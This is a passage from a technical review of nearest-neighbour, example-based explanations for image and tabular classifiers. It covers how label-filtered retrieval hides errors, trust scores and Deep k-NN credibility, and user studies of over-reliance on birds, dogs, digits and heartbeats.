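These diagnoses depend on knowing that the prediction is wrong, and most also need the true label. Bacha and George use the true label in the loss, Bilgin and Gunestas compare the neighbours with it, and the counterfactual method uses it as the target. A user deciding whether to accept a prediction doesn't have the true label. If an Elegant Tern is misclassified and the five retrieved examples are Caspian Terns, the developer can see what the network confused it with, but to the user the examples look like the explanation of a correct prediction. An expert who could distinguish the two species would see the mistake without the examples.

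A rough calculation shows how little a convincing set of examples should change the user's mind. Suppose the examples look convincing for 90% of correct predictions and 80% of wrong ones. With the bird classifier's error rate of 14.17%, the probability of an error when the examples look convincing is

$$\frac{0.1417 \times 0.80}{0.1417 \times 0.80 + 0.8583 \times 0.90} \approx 0.13 .$$

Convincing examples should lower the user's estimate of the chance of an error only from about 14% to 13%. Unconvincing examples would be more informative, since they would raise it to about 25%. For look-alike species, the examples may be equally convincing whether the prediction is right or wrong, in which case they don't help the user decide whether to accept it.

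## What the labels of unfiltered neighbours reveal

With a label filter, every example has the predicted label, so the labels can't help the reader judge the prediction. In an unfiltered search, a neighbour's label can differ from the prediction. If this happens more often when the prediction is wrong, the reader can learn something about the risk of error from the labels.

### How much a mismatch should count

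Suppose a model classifies 90% of queries correctly, and the nearest neighbour's label differs from the prediction for 60% of the errors and 8% of the correct predictions. For 1,000 queries, we would expect the following.

| Nearest neighbour's label | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the prediction | 60 | 72 | 45% |
| Matches the prediction | 40 | 828 | 5% |
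| All queries | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.08} \approx 0.45 .$$

With a label filter, the labels match for every error and every correct prediction, so the calculation becomes

$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 1} = 0.10 .$$

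The filter therefore removes both the warning a mismatch would give and the reassurance an unfiltered match would give. A filtered match looks the same on screen as an unfiltered one, so a reader who doesn't know about the filter may think the chance of error has fallen to 5% when it is still 10%.

In this example, a prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong after a mismatch. Rejecting every mismatched prediction would avoid 60 errors but lose 72 correct predictions. At these rates, a mismatch is a good reason to check a prediction but not to reject it. How informative a mismatch is depends on how much more common it is among wrong predictions than among right ones, which here is 7.5 times. If mismatches were equally common in both groups, the neighbours' labels would not help identify errors, even without a filter.

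### Counting labels at every layer

A program can use the neighbours' labels to estimate how well the training data support a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer of a network, not only the last:

1. At each layer, find the k training examples whose representations are closest to the query's.
2. Collect their training labels.
3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours at all layers that carry a different label.
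4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, a group of labelled inputs that the network did not train on.

The count in step 3 is the nonconformity of the query $x$ with the candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \bigl\lvert \{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\} \bigr\rvert ,$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, with repeats. If $A$ is the collection of nonconformity values for the calibration inputs, each computed with the input's true label, then step 4 gives

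$$p_j(x) = \frac{\lvert \{\, \alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j) \,\} \rvert}{\lvert A \rvert} .$$

The method predicts the label with the highest $p_j(x)$ and calls that value the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, so the search returns 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are labelled A, the nonconformity of A is 60, the number of neighbours with other labels. If only 30 of 750 calibration inputs have a nonconformity of 60 or more, the credibility of A is 4%. It is this low, even though 80% of the neighbours are labelled A, because most calibration inputs have more uniform neighbours. With a label filter, every neighbour would share the predicted label, so that label's nonconformity would be zero and its credibility 100% for every query.

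Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. They then gave the digit and house-number networks inputs unlike their training data. The table compares the average credibility with the average probability the network assigned to its prediction.

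| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Network's probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | photographs of objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | house numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Low values are appropriate here, so credibility did better in all four cases. The evidence is weaker for ordinary errors, because on normal test images the network's probability followed its accuracy more closely than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel reply that the network gave nearly every image a probability above 0.8, while credibility values covered more of the available range.

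Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. Some of these images were mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, and others were ambiguous.

The method depends on unfiltered labels, but Papernot and McDaniel filtered by label when they displayed neighbours for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. An ImageNet network had labelled the photograph "basketball". They showed the ten nearest training images from that class, seven of black players and three of white players. Many of the images included a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the ten nearest images from the new class all showed white tennis players against a green background. The researchers suggest that the ball, perhaps along with skin colour,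 may have contributed to the first prediction. The filter did little harm here because they already knew the prediction was wrong.

### Comparing the distances to two classes

A mismatch doesn't show how much closer the other class is. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, measure this with a trust score, which divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class:

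$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat{c}(x)} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat{c}(x)})} ,$$

where $H_c$ contains the training examples labelled $c$, after the removal of a chosen fraction that lie in sparse regions of the class. A score below 1 means that another class is closer to the query than the predicted one.

In the earlier six-example case, the model predicts A, but the nearest A is at distance 1.3 and the nearest B is at 0.9. With all six examples kept, the trust score is 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69, which indicates a possible error. A filtered search discards the B examples, so this score can't be calculated from its results.

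Removing examples from sparse regions stops a single stray or mislabelled example from causing a false alarm, but it can also suppress a correct warning. If the method removed b1, the score would rise to 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. If it also removed b2, the nearest remaining B would be at 1.4, the score would be 1.08, and the warning would disappear even though the model's prediction would still be wrong.

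Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably doesn't. The score can still miss errors where classes overlap, because even the best classifier makes mistakes there, and a model that makes the same mistakes can get a high score.

In experiments on five small datasets with three types of classifier, the trust score consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the model's own confidence. It also did better than a version that ignored the prediction and compared the two nearest classes. Its advantage over the model's confidence shrank as a digit classifier became more accurate during training.

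On larger image datasets, the score gave little or no improvement over the model's confidence. Jiang and colleagues call the result for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, essentially negative. The network was only 70.48% accurate on it, so it made many errors that the score could have caught. They tried several representations from the end of the network and saw little difference.

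### When neighbours share the mistake

Neighbours found using a network's last layer provide little independent evidence about its prediction. Training examples with embeddings very close to the query's usually receive the same prediction, and most also have that label. If the network places an unusual example of class B among examples of class A, an unfiltered search may return only As, much as it returned only contradictions for Rajani and colleagues' misclassified sentence pair.

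*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) gives some idea of how closely neighbours can match a network that classifies the spectra of supernovae and similar events. A vote among the 15 nearest neighbours was 86.8% accurate, compared with 86.6% for the network's own classifier. Training encourages the network to give spectra of the same class similar embeddings, which helps to explain the close match.

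We can work out what similar accuracy implies about mismatches. Let $r$ be the share of queries for which only the network is right, $w$ the share for which only the neighbours' vote is right, and $u$ the share for which both are wrong but give different labels. Then

$$\Pr(\text{network wrong} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{w + u}{r + w + u} .$$

The network's accuracy minus the vote's accuracy is $r - w$. If the two are equally accurate, $r$ equals $w$, and the network is wrong in at least half of all mismatches. Each mismatch is then a serious warning, but mismatches may be very rare. A vote that always repeated the network's prediction would have the same accuracy and never produce a mismatch. To judge whether removing the filter is worthwhile, a developer therefore needs to know how often the neighbours' vote differs from the network's prediction when the network is wrong, as well as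 the vote's accuracy.

Neighbours from earlier layers have more varied labels. For the traffic-sign network, Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among the 75 nearest neighbours at each layer and found that the number fell from the input towards the output. Much of the variety in the early layers has little to do with errors, because it also appears for queries that the network classifies correctly. A developer who displays early-layer neighbours would therefore get more mismatches but also more false alarms. Comparing the count with counts from a calibration set, as Papernot and McDaniel do, helps distinguish unusual disagreement from normal disagreement.

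The more recent *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) measures a query's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class, not just the predicted class and the closest other class. It combines these similarities with the model's class probabilities to estimate whether the prediction is trustworthy.

Neighbours improve such an estimate only if they add information that the probabilities lack. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, find that measures of how well an embedding separates the classes add little to the probability of the predicted class, because that probability already reflects the same information. This would explain why the trust score did poorly on images. A measure of how typical the query is of a class did help. Their detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the embedding and measures the distance, in what remains, to the nearest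 training examples of a class. It then combines this distance with the network's probability.

If the class is the predicted one, a label filter keeps the examples needed for this measure. Ordinary embedding distance can also be informative. In the supernova study, an unfamiliar spectrum was 0.21 to 0.24 from its nearest neighbours, almost twice the distance for a familiar one (0.12 to 0.13). The unfamiliar spectrum's neighbours also came from more than one type of supernova.

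Shin and Kim's result matters most for a program that already has the network's probability. Neighbours' labels can still be useful to a reader who does not see that probability or does not know how to interpret it, even if they add no information to it.

### Mistakes on the examples as a warning

People easily notice when the model gets an example wrong, which can warn them about its prediction. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with a model's help. Half the participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half identified a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the model's predictions. For half the cases, they also saw weights or highlights showing which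 features had influenced the model. For the other half, they saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it.

The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 62.5% of them, below its normal accuracy on either task.

| Condition | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Predictions with feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
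| Predictions with examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they or the model did alone. They could not have done this by copying the nearest example's label, which would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for profession. When the model was wrong, feature explanations made people less accurate than they were alone, while examples made little difference.

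Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for both tasks shows how informative the model's mistakes on the examples were.

| Model's predictions for the two examples | Cases where the model was right | Cases where the model was wrong | Wrong predictions that participants overrode correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 |

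Whenever the model was wrong on both examples, it was also wrong on the query. Participants decided correctly in 20 of these 23 cases. In eight of the cases, they had first made the wrong decision on their own, and the examples led them to the right one in seven. Participants who noticed the two mistakes generally became more confident in their own judgment and looked for why the model had failed.

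A single misclassified example was not informative, since the model was wrong on 37% of the queries that had one, almost exactly its error rate for all the cases. But it may still have discouraged people from accepting correct predictions. When the model was right and the participant had initially been wrong, participants accepted the model's answer in 21 of 27 cases if it was right on both examples, but in only 5 of 15 if it was wrong on one. This fits Hanawa and colleagues' worry that a confusing example can make people reject a good prediction.

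These numbers are small, and the cases may have differed in other ways. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them pay closer attention than usual. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, but the most useful warning came from seeing each neighbour's label next to the model's prediction for it, rather than from the labels alone.

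Filtering by training label would probably hide much of this warning, because it removes examples like b2 in the six-example case, which the model misclassified in the same way as the query.

Chen and colleagues also searched for neighbours by similarity between the original inputs. Their models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no last-layer embedding. Searching this way may have made the neighbours more independent of the model. Searching in a network's last layer might produce fewer examples that the model got wrong.

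### Showing the mixture of classes

Doctors can also use neighbours from several classes. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for classifying heartbeats as normal or as one of three types of abnormal beat. It finds the 50 training heartbeats closest to the query in the last hidden layer. A row of coloured dots shows their classes in order of similarity, and a bar chart shows the number in each class. Users can select dots to see the corresponding heartbeats overlaid.

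Eleven physicians and three medical students tried this interface and a baseline that showed the predicted class, its probability and the most important parts of the signal. They accepted 48% of wrong predictions with the neighbours and 73% with the baseline. They accepted 70% of correct predictions with the neighbours and 64% with the baseline. The neighbours seem to have reduced over-reliance without making people accept fewer correct predictions, though each participant saw only four wrong predictions in each condition. Participants who did not accept a wrong prediction often asked for more information instead of choosing another class.

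Seven participants who saw the baseline leaned towards the correct class but then found reasons to accept the model's wrong answer. When shown the neighbours, some participants were able to disregard the majority class. For one heartbeat, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that these had a small wave that the query lacked. The abnormal neighbours lacked it too, and the participant correctly chose their class. A filter would have left only the normal heartbeats, though their difference from the query might still have made the participant suspicious.

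The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the class labels, because the two interfaces differed in several ways. All participants said they relied less on the prediction when the overlaid heartbeats varied a lot, and such variation can appear within a single class.

Labels can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. The experts who labelled the heartbeats had seen the beats before and after each one, but the model and the participants had not. Some almost identical heartbeats therefore had different labels, which confused several participants. Another problem was that one rare type of abnormal beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the search sometimes could not find 50 good matches and filled the list with beats from other classes. Participants did not realise that this could explain the poor neighbours.

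### Predicting where a classifier will fail

In the studies by Chen and Suresh and their colleagues, people saw the model's prediction. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, instead asked 149 people to predict a classifier's output. The classifier sorted photographs by whether they were about baseball, and most of those that were not showed other sports. In the second and third blocks of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map of features, which were extracted by a network trained on general images.

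In the last block, people who saw neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 14.3 of 20 photographs, compared with 12.8 for people who did not. The higher score is only slightly above the 14 they would have got by assuming that the classifier was always right, since it was right on 14 of the 20. The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and people did worse when few of them belonged to it. Participants seem to have predicted the class that the neighbours suggested, whether or not the classifier chose it.

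Seeing neighbours also made people less accurate at judging the photographs themselves. The group shown neighbours had correctly judged whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time before seeing them. With neighbours, its accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of people who saw neighbours answered correctly, against 99% of those who didn't. The effect would probably be smaller in normal use, because Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class, but it shows that mismatched neighbours can mislead people who would have been right without them.

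### Language models as participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, reran Chen and colleagues' tasks with 14 language models in place of people. The original cases were not available, so the researchers built similar ones from public data. Each model answered 416 cases per task under three conditions: no advice, a prediction with feature weights, and a prediction with two neighbours, each shown with its true label and the classifier's prediction for it.

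On the income task, people did best with neighbours, second best without advice and worst with feature weights. Four of the language models reproduced this order: GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.8 Opus and Mistral Small 3.2. The rank correlation with the human order was positive for all 14 models, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because half of the six possible orders of three conditions have a positive correlation. Nine models had a correlation of 0.5, which means that two adjacent conditions were swapped, but the correlation doesn't show whether neighbours still came first. For six of the 14, the uncertainty interval also included negative values.

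The profession task was less useful because the language models were already very accurate without advice, so the examples could improve their accuracy only slightly. In both tasks, the condition without advice also lacked the classifier's prediction, so any gain over it combines the effect of the prediction with that of the neighbours. The rankings support Chen and colleagues' finding that this kind of example can improve decisions, but not their explanation that people learned to doubt the classifier from its mistakes on the examples.

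## How people judge predictions when all examples share the predicted label

With a label filter, the only sign of a possible error is that the examples do not look much like the query. Whether people notice this depends on how well they know the classes and on which members of the predicted class they see.

### The distinction task

In a distinction task, a person sees a query, the predicted label and sometimes an explanation, and accepts or rejects the label. Accepting a right prediction and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct. The person does not have to name the true class. *PCNN* notes that many studies using this task showed only examples from the predicted class.

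If $e$ is the share of predictions that are wrong, $r$ the share of right predictions that people accept and $w$ the share of wrong predictions that they accept, the accuracy of their decisions is

$$(1 - e)\, r + e\,(1 - w).$$

$w$ measures over-reliance. A person who accepts every prediction has an accuracy of $1 - e$, which is 90% for a model that errs on one query in ten. Researchers therefore usually include many more errors than the model would normally make. This makes over-reliance easier to measure, but accuracy in the study can then differ a lot from accuracy in normal use.

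### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran the task on ImageNet photographs and again on photographs of 120 dog breeds. The final sample was 320 people recruited online, who each judged 30 photographs. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label. One group saw nothing more, three groups also saw a heatmap of the important regions, and one group also saw the three training images from the predicted class whose embeddings were nearest to the query's.

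The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Half of these errors were adversarial, meaning the researchers had caused them by making tiny changes to the pixels.

On ImageNet, the group shown neighbours was the most accurate, at 76.08%, compared with 72.44% for the group shown only confidence scores. Its lead was statistically significant over two of the heatmap groups, but the researchers do not report a significant lead over the group shown only confidence scores. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.71% to 57.20%, a statistically significant drop.

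The results for unaltered photographs show how the two kinds of decision changed.

| Task | Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | with three neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% |
| Dog breeds | confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Dog breeds | with three neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% |

For ImageNet, neighbours helped people slightly, both in accepting correct predictions and in rejecting wrong ones. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, even the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. Neighbours that all share the predicted label can therefore expose an error when the reader can see how the classes differ. For dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog in place of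 a Gordon setter. They made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong predictions, and the increase was larger for wrong ones.

On ImageNet, the effect of neighbours also depended on the network's confidence. When the network gave a wrong label a probability below 0.3, people rejected the label 88.6% of the time with neighbours and 78.6% without. When the probability was at least 0.8, they rejected it 44.8% of the time with neighbours and 43.2% without, so neighbours hardly helped with confident errors. For dogs, neighbours made people reject fewer errors at every level of confidence.

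Whether neighbours seem useful for dog breeds depends on how many predictions are wrong. They raised acceptance by 4.4 percentage points for right predictions and 8.7 points for wrong ones. With this mix of easy and hard photographs, they would therefore increase overall accuracy if fewer than about 34% of predictions were wrong:

$$e < \frac{4.4}{4.4 + 8.7} \approx 0.34 .$$

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted their results to match the full collection of dog photographs, about 71% of which the network classified correctly with high confidence. After this adjustment, people who saw neighbours had the highest accuracy of any group, at 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5. In the experiment itself, showing neighbours had reduced accuracy, and people who saw them had accepted two thirds of the wrong breeds.

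### Bird species

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) repeated the task with birds from CUB-200. About 60 people saw each of six displays, and half the predictions were wrong.

One group judged a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 20 training images closest to the query and predicts their most common label. The display showed up to five of these images, the nearest ones with the predicted label. These images had helped decide the prediction, so presenting them as reasons was accurate. But the label filter removed the neighbours that belonged to other bird species. Participants did see the classifier's confidence, which was the share of the 20 images with the predicted label, so a confidence of 55% meant that nine of the neighbours belonged to other species.

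People in this experiment accepted 81.5% of all bird predictions and 66.8% of the wrong ones. *PCNN* mistakenly cites 81.5% as the acceptance rate for wrong predictions. The published accuracy of 64.75% rules that out, because accepting 81.5% of the wrong predictions would have limited accuracy to about 59% on an even mix of right and wrong predictions.

Because half the predictions were wrong, we can calculate both acceptance rates for every group from its overall acceptance $s$ and its accuracy $q$:

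$$r = s + q - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad w = s - q + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| Classifier | Display | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no neighbours | 89.8% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour | up to five neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr | neighbours | 92.9% | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr | neighbours with boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr | neighbours | 92.7% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
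| CHM-Corr | neighbours with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% |

The first two rows fit the results for dogs, since people with neighbours accepted more predictions of both kinds. But the first group judged a different classifier, a ResNet-50 neural network, and different photographs. Some of the difference may come from the errors themselves.

This problem is clearer in a parallel experiment with ImageNet photographs. By the same calculation, people accepted about 29% of wrong predictions without neighbours and 44% with them. In the 2021 ImageNet comparison, however, neighbours slightly reduced over-reliance. The 2021 comparison is better evidence because all its groups judged the same network's predictions.

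EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr re-rank the 50 nearest training images by comparing small patches, such as one bird's head with another's. One display drew boxes around the five pairs of patches that decided each match, and the other had no boxes. Both displays used the label filter, but the boxes reduced acceptance of wrong predictions by about 15 percentage points for each classifier, and acceptance of right predictions by seven or eight points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when a box covered an uninformative patch or part of the background.

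These boxes gave people a specific claim to check, such as whether two beaks matched, though they did not show the other species that had competed with the prediction. Without the boxes, people had only a general impression that two birds looked alike, which was not enough for the hardest pairs. With the ordinary neighbour display, participants accepted "Western Gull" for a California Gull 21 times and "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern 13 times.

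### Familiar digits

People who know the classes well can also become more lenient towards errors. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Participants rated each label's correctness from 1 to 5 instead of accepting or rejecting it.

One group saw the three nearest training images from a twin system. The control group saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups saw the same amount of material. The paper describes no explicit label filter, but a twin system that compares contributions tends to favor examples that share the predicted label.

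In the first experiment, with 165 participants and error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%, people gave wrong classifications an average rating of 1.82 with relevant examples and 1.62 with unrelated digits. In the second, with 184 participants and error rates between 4% and 28%, the ratings were 1.40 and 1.24. Both differences were statistically significant, while ratings of correct classifications hardly changed. Eoin Kenny, Molly Quinn and Mark Keane had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with an error rate of 20%.

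The effect is small. All the averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so most people still recognised the mistakes. Some may have given a higher rating because the examples showed why the network had confused the digits, not because they thought the label was right. The researchers asked separately how reasonable each classification was, which should have captured this reaction, but examples had no consistent effect on those ratings.

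People also rated errors as more correct when they saw more of them. In the first experiment, the average rating rose from 1.23 at an error rate of 3% to 1.93 at 30%. Each person judged 30 classifications, so the 3% condition contained only one error, and an unusually obvious mistake would have lowered its average. Trust in the system depended on the error rate, but examples had no measurable effect. Ford and colleagues conclude that examples can soften people's judgment of a particular error without improving their opinion of the system.

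### An unfamiliar script

People who read English can already tell a 6 from a 0, so *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) compared ordinary digits with digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. The 96 participants were native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each participant judged 21 classifications per script, nine of them wrong. Every classification came with three nearest neighbours from a twin system. Before starting each script, participants saw the average image of every digit with its name.

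| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right classifications | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right classifications identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |

The last two rows count ratings of 4 or 5 as "right" and ratings of 1 or 2 as "wrong", and leave out neutral ratings. When people gave a Kannada error a non-neutral rating, they judged it right more often than wrong. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they did not seem to realise that the unfamiliar errors needed more care. They rated the examples for wrong classifications as slightly more helpful in Kannada (3.71) than in ordinary digits (3.49).

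Ford and Keane conclude that examples did not help people identify the Kannada errors. Their experiment cannot show this, because nobody judged the digits without examples. It does provide good evidence that people who see nearest neighbours miss far more errors in an unfamiliar domain than in a familiar one. The researchers matched the two sets of images for structural similarity, so differences in similarity are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

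In the 2021 experiment, people shown neighbours were no more accurate on dog breeds they said they knew (56.4%) than on the rest (57.8%). Technical knowledge also made little difference. Six machine-learning researchers familiar with nearest-neighbour methods were 76.7% accurate on ImageNet photographs, almost the same as other participants, though six people are too few for a precise comparison. Recognising an error seems to require knowing how much the members of a class vary and where the next class begins, which people do not learn just by having heard of the class or by understanding the retrieval method.

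### What the comparison groups saw

The groups labelled "no explanation" in the dog and bird experiments also saw examples of the predicted class. Before each question in the 2021 dog experiment, every participant saw three random training images that the network had correctly and confidently assigned to that class. In the bird experiment, everyone first saw six images of the predicted species. These experiments therefore measure what nearest neighbours add for people who have already seen other members of the predicted class, rather than the effect of seeing examples compared with seeing none.

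Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used a different control. Their 274 participants first named the species of a bird with the help of a reference image for each option, then saw an AI suggestion and could change their answer. The control group saw only the suggestion, while another group also saw the two nearest training images. The suggestion was right for seven of the 12 birds.

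| | Suggestion only | With two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the suggestion was wrong | 88.8% | 79.3% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the suggestion was right | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.4% |

Recording people's answers before they see the AI's suggestion separates those the suggestion misled from those who would have been wrong anyway. Showing neighbours made participants more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and final accuracy hardly changed.

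Casolin and colleagues neither filtered their search by label nor printed the neighbours' labels. For four of the five wrong suggestions, both neighbours belonged to the suggested species, so a filter would have returned the same images. Leaving out the filter therefore gave people almost no additional warning.

| Study | Examples | Share of wrong predictions | What the comparison group saw |
|---|---|---|---|
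| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet and dogs | three nearest from the predicted class | two thirds | three random images from the predicted class |
| Nguyen and colleagues, birds | up to five nearest from the predicted class | half | six images from the predicted class, with another classifier |
| Ford and colleagues, digits | three nearest from a twin system | 3% to 60% | three unrelated digits |
| Ford and Keane, Kannada | three nearest from a twin system | 43% | no such group |
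| Casolin and colleagues, birds | two nearest from any class, unlabelled | 42% | a reference image for each species |

### Whether the filter or the ranking hides the error

Either part of a filtered search could hide a wrong prediction. The filter removes examples that might suggest a better label. The ranking leaves out typical examples of the wrongly predicted class, though seeing them might make the mismatch obvious.

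Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people nearest examples and typical examples, each with and without the filter. None of these experiments did this, but some varied either the type of example or the filter and kept the other fixed. *PCNN*, for example, varies only the filter, comparing neighbours from the predicted class with neighbours from several classes.

The dog experiment gives indirect evidence about the ranking. Both groups saw random, confidently classified members of the predicted breed, and one also saw the nearest members. Adding the nearest members raised acceptance of wrong predictions from 58% to 67%. Both groups saw only images from the predicted breed, so the filter cannot explain the difference. Choosing close matches probably contributed, but showing more images may also have made the prediction seem better supported.

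The filter still matters, because people accepted 58% of the wrong breed predictions after seeing only the random images. From images of the wrong breed, people can see that a dog looks unusual for that breed, but not that it looks normal for another.

### Showing typical members instead

In 2025, Ford and Keane kept the filter but tested a different way to rank examples. Their method, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, shows typical members of the predicted class instead of the nearest ones.

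1. For 1,000 training images of each class, use the explanation method LIME to find the regions that most affect the network's prediction. LIME does this by altering parts of an image and recording how the output changes.
2. Combine regions that recur across the class into masks. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some pixels and ignores the rest.
3. Use a second method, SAGE, to estimate how much each mask matters to the network's confidence across the class, and discard the unimportant ones.
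4. Group similar masks and keep one from each group, up to seven per class.
5. Compute the class prototype, its pixel-by-pixel median image.
6. For a new query, find the predicted class and show the three training images from that class that are closest to its prototype within the masks.

The score in the last step is

$$L(x') = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl\lVert M^i \odot (x' - P_c) \bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

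where $x'$ is a candidate image, $P_c$ is the prototype of the predicted class $c$, $M^i$ is one of the $k$ masks for that class, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Lower scores are better. The constant $\rho$ multiplies every score equally, so it cannot affect the ranking.

Suppose an image has three pixels, the prototype is (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), and one mask keeps the first and third pixels. A candidate with values (0.8, 0.7, 0.7) scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Another with values (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) scores $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The method ranks the first candidate higher, even though its middle pixel is far from the prototype's, because the mask excludes that pixel.

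Ford and Keane tested the method on Kannada digits with 98 native English speakers recruited online. Each person rated 36 classifications, half of them wrong. One group saw the three nearest members of the predicted class, and the other saw three chosen by the new method. Both groups saw the same queries and predictions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the choice of examples better than the bird experiment does.

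| | Nearest members | Typical members |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgments | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People who saw typical members rated wrong classifications as less correct, by 0.34, and the effect differed significantly between right and wrong classifications ($p = 0.003$). If the groups were equal in size, the reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.57 for this reduction, so the benefit is probably real but could be quite small. For right classifications, the same calculation gives an interval from a fall of about 0.19 to a rise of about 0.15. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of confidence in right classifications, but not a slight one. The published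 statistics imply 100 participants instead of 98, but this discrepancy is too small to affect these conclusions.

The result supports the idea that ranking by closeness helps to hide errors, since both groups saw only members of the predicted class and typical members worked better than nearest ones. But no group judged the digits without examples, so we can't conclude that typical members worked better than showing nothing. Also, no group saw typical members chosen without the masks, so simply picking the images closest to the prototype might have worked just as well.

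Typical examples could be less helpful when a correct prediction is about an unusual member of its class. In the 2021 experiment, the network correctly labelled a photograph of partly hidden African hunting dogs, and the nearest neighbours gave people a clearer view of such animals. Showing neighbours raised acceptance of correct, low-confidence ImageNet predictions from 75.5% to 83.9%. Typical members of the class might have looked too different from some of these images to reassure people as much.

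The prototype also suits small, centred digits better than photographs. A pixel-by-pixel median of birds in many positions would be blurry. Even if the images were aligned, a single prototype could misrepresent a species whose males and females look different, so a female might seem a poor match for her own species.

### Whether typical examples depend on the query

The ranking formula does not include the query $x$. It scores each candidate only against the class's prototype and masks. In the three-pixel example, the first candidate would still rank higher even if the query were identical to the second.

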